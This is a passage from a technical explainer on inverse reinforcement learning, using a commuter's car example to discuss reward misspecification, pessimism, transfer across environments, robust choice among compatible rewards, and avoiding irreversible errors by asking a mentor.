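For example, suppose the commuter takes the pleasant route, worth 0.8, on 999 mornings out of 1,000, and on the other morning tries a farm track that ends at a locked gate and is worth 0. The learned reward gives the pleasant route its correct value but gives the track a value of 1. Its average error on the recorded trips is 0.001. A car that maximizes this reward takes the track every morning and each time gets 0.8 less than it would on the pleasant route.

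A smaller average error may not help. If the commuter took the track only once in a million mornings, the average error would be 0.000001, but the car would still lose 0.8 every day. The car's loss depends on the error on the trips it makes, and it makes exactly those trips on which the reward is too high.

A penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour gives some protection. Under the KL penalty used in RLHF, the best policy multiplies the recorded odds of taking the track, 1 to 999, by exp(0.2η), where 0.2 is the track's apparent advantage and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The car takes the track on 0.7 per cent of mornings at η = 10 and on 96 per cent at η = 50.

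If the learned reward gave the value of every policy to within ε, a policy that optimized it would be within 2ε of optimal under the true reward. This condition is strong because it includes policies that nobody would want to use. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) prove a guarantee from two weaker conditions. The learned reward must be accurate on one near-optimal policy and never exceed the true reward.

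The proof takes three steps. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one, and suppose that the learned reward gives the value of π* to within ε. Then

true value of π̂ ≥ learned value of π̂ ≥ learned value of π* ≥ true value of π* − ε.

The first step holds because the learned reward never exceeds the true reward, the second because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, and the third because the learned reward is accurate on π*. Errors on other policies are harmless if they are underestimates. The learned reward overestimates the farm track, which violates this condition.

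To meet the second condition, Zhao and colleagues use pessimism, a standard idea in reinforcement learning from recorded data. Their algorithm lowers each estimated reward by an amount that grows as the data become sparser. A road with few recorded trips therefore gets a low score unless the evidence for it is strong.

In IRL, pessimism protects the car against errors from limited data, but the car may still be using a wrong reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour. The algorithm returns an estimate for each reward that fits this behaviour, and the theorem compares each estimate with the exact reward it stands for. The theorem does not determine which of these rewards is the true one.

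### Moving to another environment

When the learner takes its reward to a new environment, the data must cover the states that matter there. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a ratio. For each state and action at each step, they divide how often a policy reaches it in the new environment by how often the recorded behaviour reached it in the old one. Let C be the largest of these ratios. The number of recorded journeys needed for an error of ε is then of order

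H⁴SAC/ε²,

up to logarithms and the number of compatible rewards that the learner wants to estimate at once. As before, H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

Because the estimates are pessimistic, only one near-optimal policy in the new environment has to satisfy this condition. Suppose such a policy visits a junction on 20 per cent of journeys, and the recorded drivers visited it on 1 per cent. If no other ratio is larger, C is 20. With 20 junctions, two turns at each and ten steps, the formula gives 8 million journeys for an error of 1 per journey. If every near-optimal policy uses a turn that no recorded driver took, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. If the learner can explore the old environment itself, the only requirement is that some policy there reaches the relevant places often enough.

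Other people's journeys can fill such gaps. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study many demonstrators who act in the same environment but have different rewards. The paper assumes, as DARKO does, that they choose actions by the same partly random rule. For each demonstrator and state, it takes the log-odds of each action against a reference action. It assumes that each demonstrator's log-odds are their own mix of the same k patterns, where k is small.

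Suppose there are two patterns, one for speed and one for comfort. If travellers with different mixes of the two pass through a junction, the learner can work out how the commuter would choose there, even if the commuter has never been there. If all of them care only about speed, the learner cannot tell from their choices how comfort would matter at that junction. A coverage constant c₀ measures how well the data can be used to detect errors that are consistent with k patterns, and it is zero when some such error cannot be detected from the data.

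The main theorem bounds each demonstrator's regret in the new environment by the sum of two errors, one in the value of the best policy and one in the value of the policy the learner chooses. Both errors have to be small because the learner doesn't use pessimism. Each error is proportional to 1/c₀ and shrinks roughly like √(k/n), where n is the number of pooled decisions. The theorem assumes the learner knows how to normalize the rewards, for example with a correct anchor action.

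Tran and colleagues tested transfer on simulated users of a recommender system by making each user's favourite genre harder to find. The pooled method had the highest return throughout. When policies spent an extra tenth of their time in states the user had never visited, the returns of two methods that learn each user's reward separately fell by about 17 percentage points, while the pooled method's return showed no clear change. Copying the users' old behaviour worked well at first but got worse as the environment changed.

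In another experiment, deleting the observations that revealed most about one pattern at selected states increased the errors related to that pattern. Deleting the same number of other observations had much less effect. This supports the theoretical claim that the variety of the data matters as well as the amount. However, all the data were synthetic, and four hidden preferences generated the rewards, which suits a method designed to find a few shared patterns. The experiments also used a computational shortcut that the theorem does not cover, though it made little difference in a direct comparison.

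### One choice for many possible rewards

When the data are compatible with several reward functions, most methods pick one and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible reward functions.

With non-negative weights of length 1, the safest fixed recommendation on the commuter's roadworks menu is the pleasant route, which could lose up to 0.35 per morning. A learner that randomly recommends the fast route on 41 per cent of mornings and the pleasant one on the rest loses at most 0.21 on average, whichever compatible weights are true. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. The commuter can use it to judge how large the average loss could be before anybody acts on the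 advice.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It computes the largest and smallest differences in value that any reward compatible with the feedback allows, and reports the midpoint, so the possible error is half the range. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees, and Rob-ReL estimates how much she would rather drive on the right of a road than on the left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the compatible rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL answers 0.2 with a possible error of 0.82. An arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by 1.64.

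An answer of 0.2 ± 0.82 doesn't even establish which side of the road Alice prefers. The robust choice can't supply the missing information, and Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee in such cases. The robust choice can also be too cautious, because it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. They defend it by arguing that their setting provides no probabilities for the rewards.

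### When the demonstrator keeps correcting the learner

The bounds for adversarial menus address many of these worries. They don't require new menus to resemble old ones, because the demonstrator's choice corrects the learner after every round. If the commuter moves to another city and keeps driving, the learner with the 12.75√d cap has a total regret of at most about 40 across both cities when there are ten features.

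This reply is strong in cases like the clinic that Besbes and colleagues describe, where a senior doctor reviews every decision. It is much weaker if the commuter sends the car out alone. Suppose the learner has seen only the old menu, so the non-negative weights that fit what it saw cover an arc of 45 degrees. Using the circumcentre then limits the shortfall to sin 22.5°, or about 0.38, on any new menu whose items are at most 1 apart. Without further feedback the arc never narrows, so the learner could lose that much every morning, with no limit on the total.

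The features must also capture what affects the commuter's choices in the new city. If the new city has steep hills and no feature records them, the weights that explained the commuter's choices in the old city may not explain the new ones. The bound assumes that one set of true weights explains both.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Even with a demonstrator present, the correction may come too late. A cap of 40 on the total shortfall allows 20 mistakes that each lose the maximum of 2. If one of them sends the car off a bridge, the commuter's later choices can't repair the damage.

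Plaut and colleagues therefore replace the sum of losses with a product. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the learner's.

A learner's average risk of catastrophe can tend to zero even though catastrophe is almost certain. Suppose the risk in round t is 1/(10√t). The average over 10,000 rounds is 0.002 and tends to zero as the rounds continue, so the learner meets the usual standard. But the risks add up to about 20, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds is about two in a billion. Keeping the total below a fixed limit wouldn't be enough either if the limit were 20. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero.

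To achieve this, their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor demonstrated that action. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one, assuming that the mentor's actions carry over to similar situations.

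The learner may still have to ask very often. If two numbers describe each situation, the learner asks in about T^(9/10) of T rounds and its regret is of order T^(−1/5), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million rounds, it asks in a quarter of them and its regret is 0.06. With ten numbers per situation, it asks in 72 per cent of the rounds, and its regret is still 0.5.

A car has to reach its destination as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to Markov decision processes in which some actions have permanent effects. They point out that some common definitions of regret compare the learner with a better policy only in the states the learner has reached. Under these definitions, the learner has no further regret after the car crashes, because all actions are then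 equally useless. They instead compare the learner with the mentor starting from the same place and following its own path, so regret includes everything the learner loses by crashing.

No learner can do well by this standard without help. If one of two unmarked roads leads to permanently good rewards and the other to permanently bad ones, a learner on its own can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice. It can avoid this problem by asking a mentor who knows the roads. Under the same kind of similarity assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that with a mentor, both the average regret and the rate at which the learner asks questions tend to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

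This guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, which need not be optimal. If the mentor would eventually have crashed too, the learner can crash without doing worse than the mentor.
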